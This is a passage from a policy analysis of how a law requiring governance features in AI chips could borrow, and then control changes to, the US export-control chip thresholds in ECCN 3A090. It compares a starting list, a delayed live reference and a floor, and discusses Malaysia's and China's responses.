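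Malaysia is only one country, and it acted under pressure. Johari told reporters that a data centre that wants American chips has to comply with American rules. The bank CIMB estimated that in a worst case the November restrictions could reduce Malaysia's 2027 growth by 0.19 percentage points. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), the Commerce Department may respond to countries that tolerate evasion by restricting imports or by adding companies to the Entity List, which names foreign parties subject to special licence requirements. Malaysia's choices therefore show that the category is easy to copy and that American chips are hard to replace, but not that Malaysian officials consider 4,800 the right threshold for a safety rule.

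Washington has offered rewards too. Representative Mast's version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, would require BIS to consider extending the "trusted" status for American chip owners to certain allied countries. Allied companies that wanted this status would have a commercial reason to count their chips by the American definition. Eastland reports that under the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment, American officials would first negotiate with key allies, and the administration would then have to impose the controls on foreign companies directly.

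In China, the category has met open resistance. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (13 May 2025) applies the parameters of 3A090 to chips from companies based in China and other embargoed countries, and lists Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. The prohibition bars anyone from using, buying, financing or servicing an item subject to the EAR if they know it is connected with a violation. BIS reasons that such chips probably depend on American software or equipment, so someone probably needed a licence to send the design to the factory and the finished chip back. Unless BIS authorised those steps, anyone who uses such a chip risks penalties, though BIS will not pursue people who obtain one only for technical analysis.

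The guidance extends export control unusually far into ordinary use. An American data centre that ran Ascend chips could be at risk even if it exported nothing. But the restriction depends on an earlier violation and does not let the government require a feature in a lawfully made chip. The guidance is also an American claim about foreign products, which other governments need not accept. China's commerce ministry responded that anyone who carried out the American measure, or helped to, might be breaking Chinese law. A worldwide mandate that cited 3A090 would face that dispute from the start, whereas a treaty could use the same formula for measuring chips without asking China to endorse BIS's list.

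Agreement among governments on which chips to count would not settle objections to the feature itself. A register of chip locations could conflict with laws that restrict the transfer of data abroad. The June 2026 U.S. House text of the Chip Security Act would require the Commerce secretary to clarify how the rules would work in countries with such laws.

### Designs between a live reference and a frozen copy

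A legislature can start with BIS's thresholds and still control how they change. Three designs do this in different ways:

- **A starting list with its own procedure.** The mandate copies the thresholds, and a domestic agency decides whether to adopt each later change.
- **A delayed live reference.** BIS's changes apply automatically, but only after a fixed period.
- **A live reference with a floor.** BIS's changes apply at once, but any chip that meets the original thresholds stays covered until the domestic agency releases it.

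The table shows how a change to 3A090 by BIS would affect each case. The second row assumes that BIS also drops the density test, which would otherwise keep the A100 in the category.

| BIS's change | Starting list | Delayed live reference | Live reference with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a component that cannot carry the feature | Component stays out unless the agency adopts the change | Component enters after the delay | Component enters at once |
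| Doubles the main threshold to 9,600 | A100 stays in unless the agency adopts the change | A100 leaves after the delay | A100 stays in |
| Adds the H20 | H20 enters if the agency adopts the change | H20 enters after the delay | H20 enters at once |

A delay gives engineers time to prepare, but a mistaken change still takes effect unless someone intervenes. A floor keeps chips covered even if BIS loosens its definition for trade reasons. If BIS removed the H200 from 3A090 to make sales to China easier, an H200 in Virginia would be as useful for training as before, and an export decision is a poor reason to release its owner from a safety duty. The numbers copied into the AI OVERWATCH Act already work as a floor for export licences. *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article in The Business Times, says the chip bills are meant to create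 law that a future president could not trade away.

The starting list gives the legislature the most control, but it can fail through neglect, as the nuclear procedure has. The Chip Security Act would have the same weakness because it sets no timetable for reviewing which chips need security mechanisms. It does set one for reviewing the mechanisms themselves, with the first assessment due within two years and annual assessments for three years after that.

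A legislature could combine the designs and give the agency deadlines. For example, if BIS changed 3A090 on 1 March 2028, the agency would have until 30 April to propose adopting, adapting or rejecting the change, and until 1 September to decide after hearing comments. If it adopted the change, operators would begin reporting newly covered chips on 1 December. A requirement to build in a circuit would apply only to designs sent to the factory after 1 September 2029, with a later end date for older designs still in production.

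The law should also specify what happens if the agency misses its deadline. If BIS's change then took effect automatically, the agency could hand control back to BIS by doing nothing, but if the change lapsed, the definition could become outdated. A reasonable compromise would let additions take effect by default for reporting duties, where mistakes are easy to reverse, but not for built-in features. BIS's removals should never take effect by default, because BIS could then lower the floor without the agency's approval.

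The floor needs to be adjustable because a fixed threshold gradually covers ordinary chips. The agency could raise it after public comment if it found that the chips this would release no longer justified the cost of supervision. The law should also specify the formula for TPP, as the AI OVERWATCH Act does.

Representative John Moolenaar's amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines "AI hardware" by ECCN, but nothing in it may be read as requiring or authorising the Commerce secretary to impose, change or remove an export control. A hardware mandate could include the same protection, so that installing a governance feature would not by itself ease a chip's export terms. It could also include the reverse rule, so that changes to export controls would affect the mandate only through the agency's own procedure.

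Several countries could use a similar arrangement. Each would put the common thresholds into its own law under its own numbering, as Malaysia did, and decide on later changes by the same deadline. Governments would sometimes decide differently, and a chip might then need the feature in one country but not in another. To limit the harm, they could agree that a country may cover more chips than the common list requires, but not fewer. A manufacturer that wanted a single design for every market would then build to the broadest national list.
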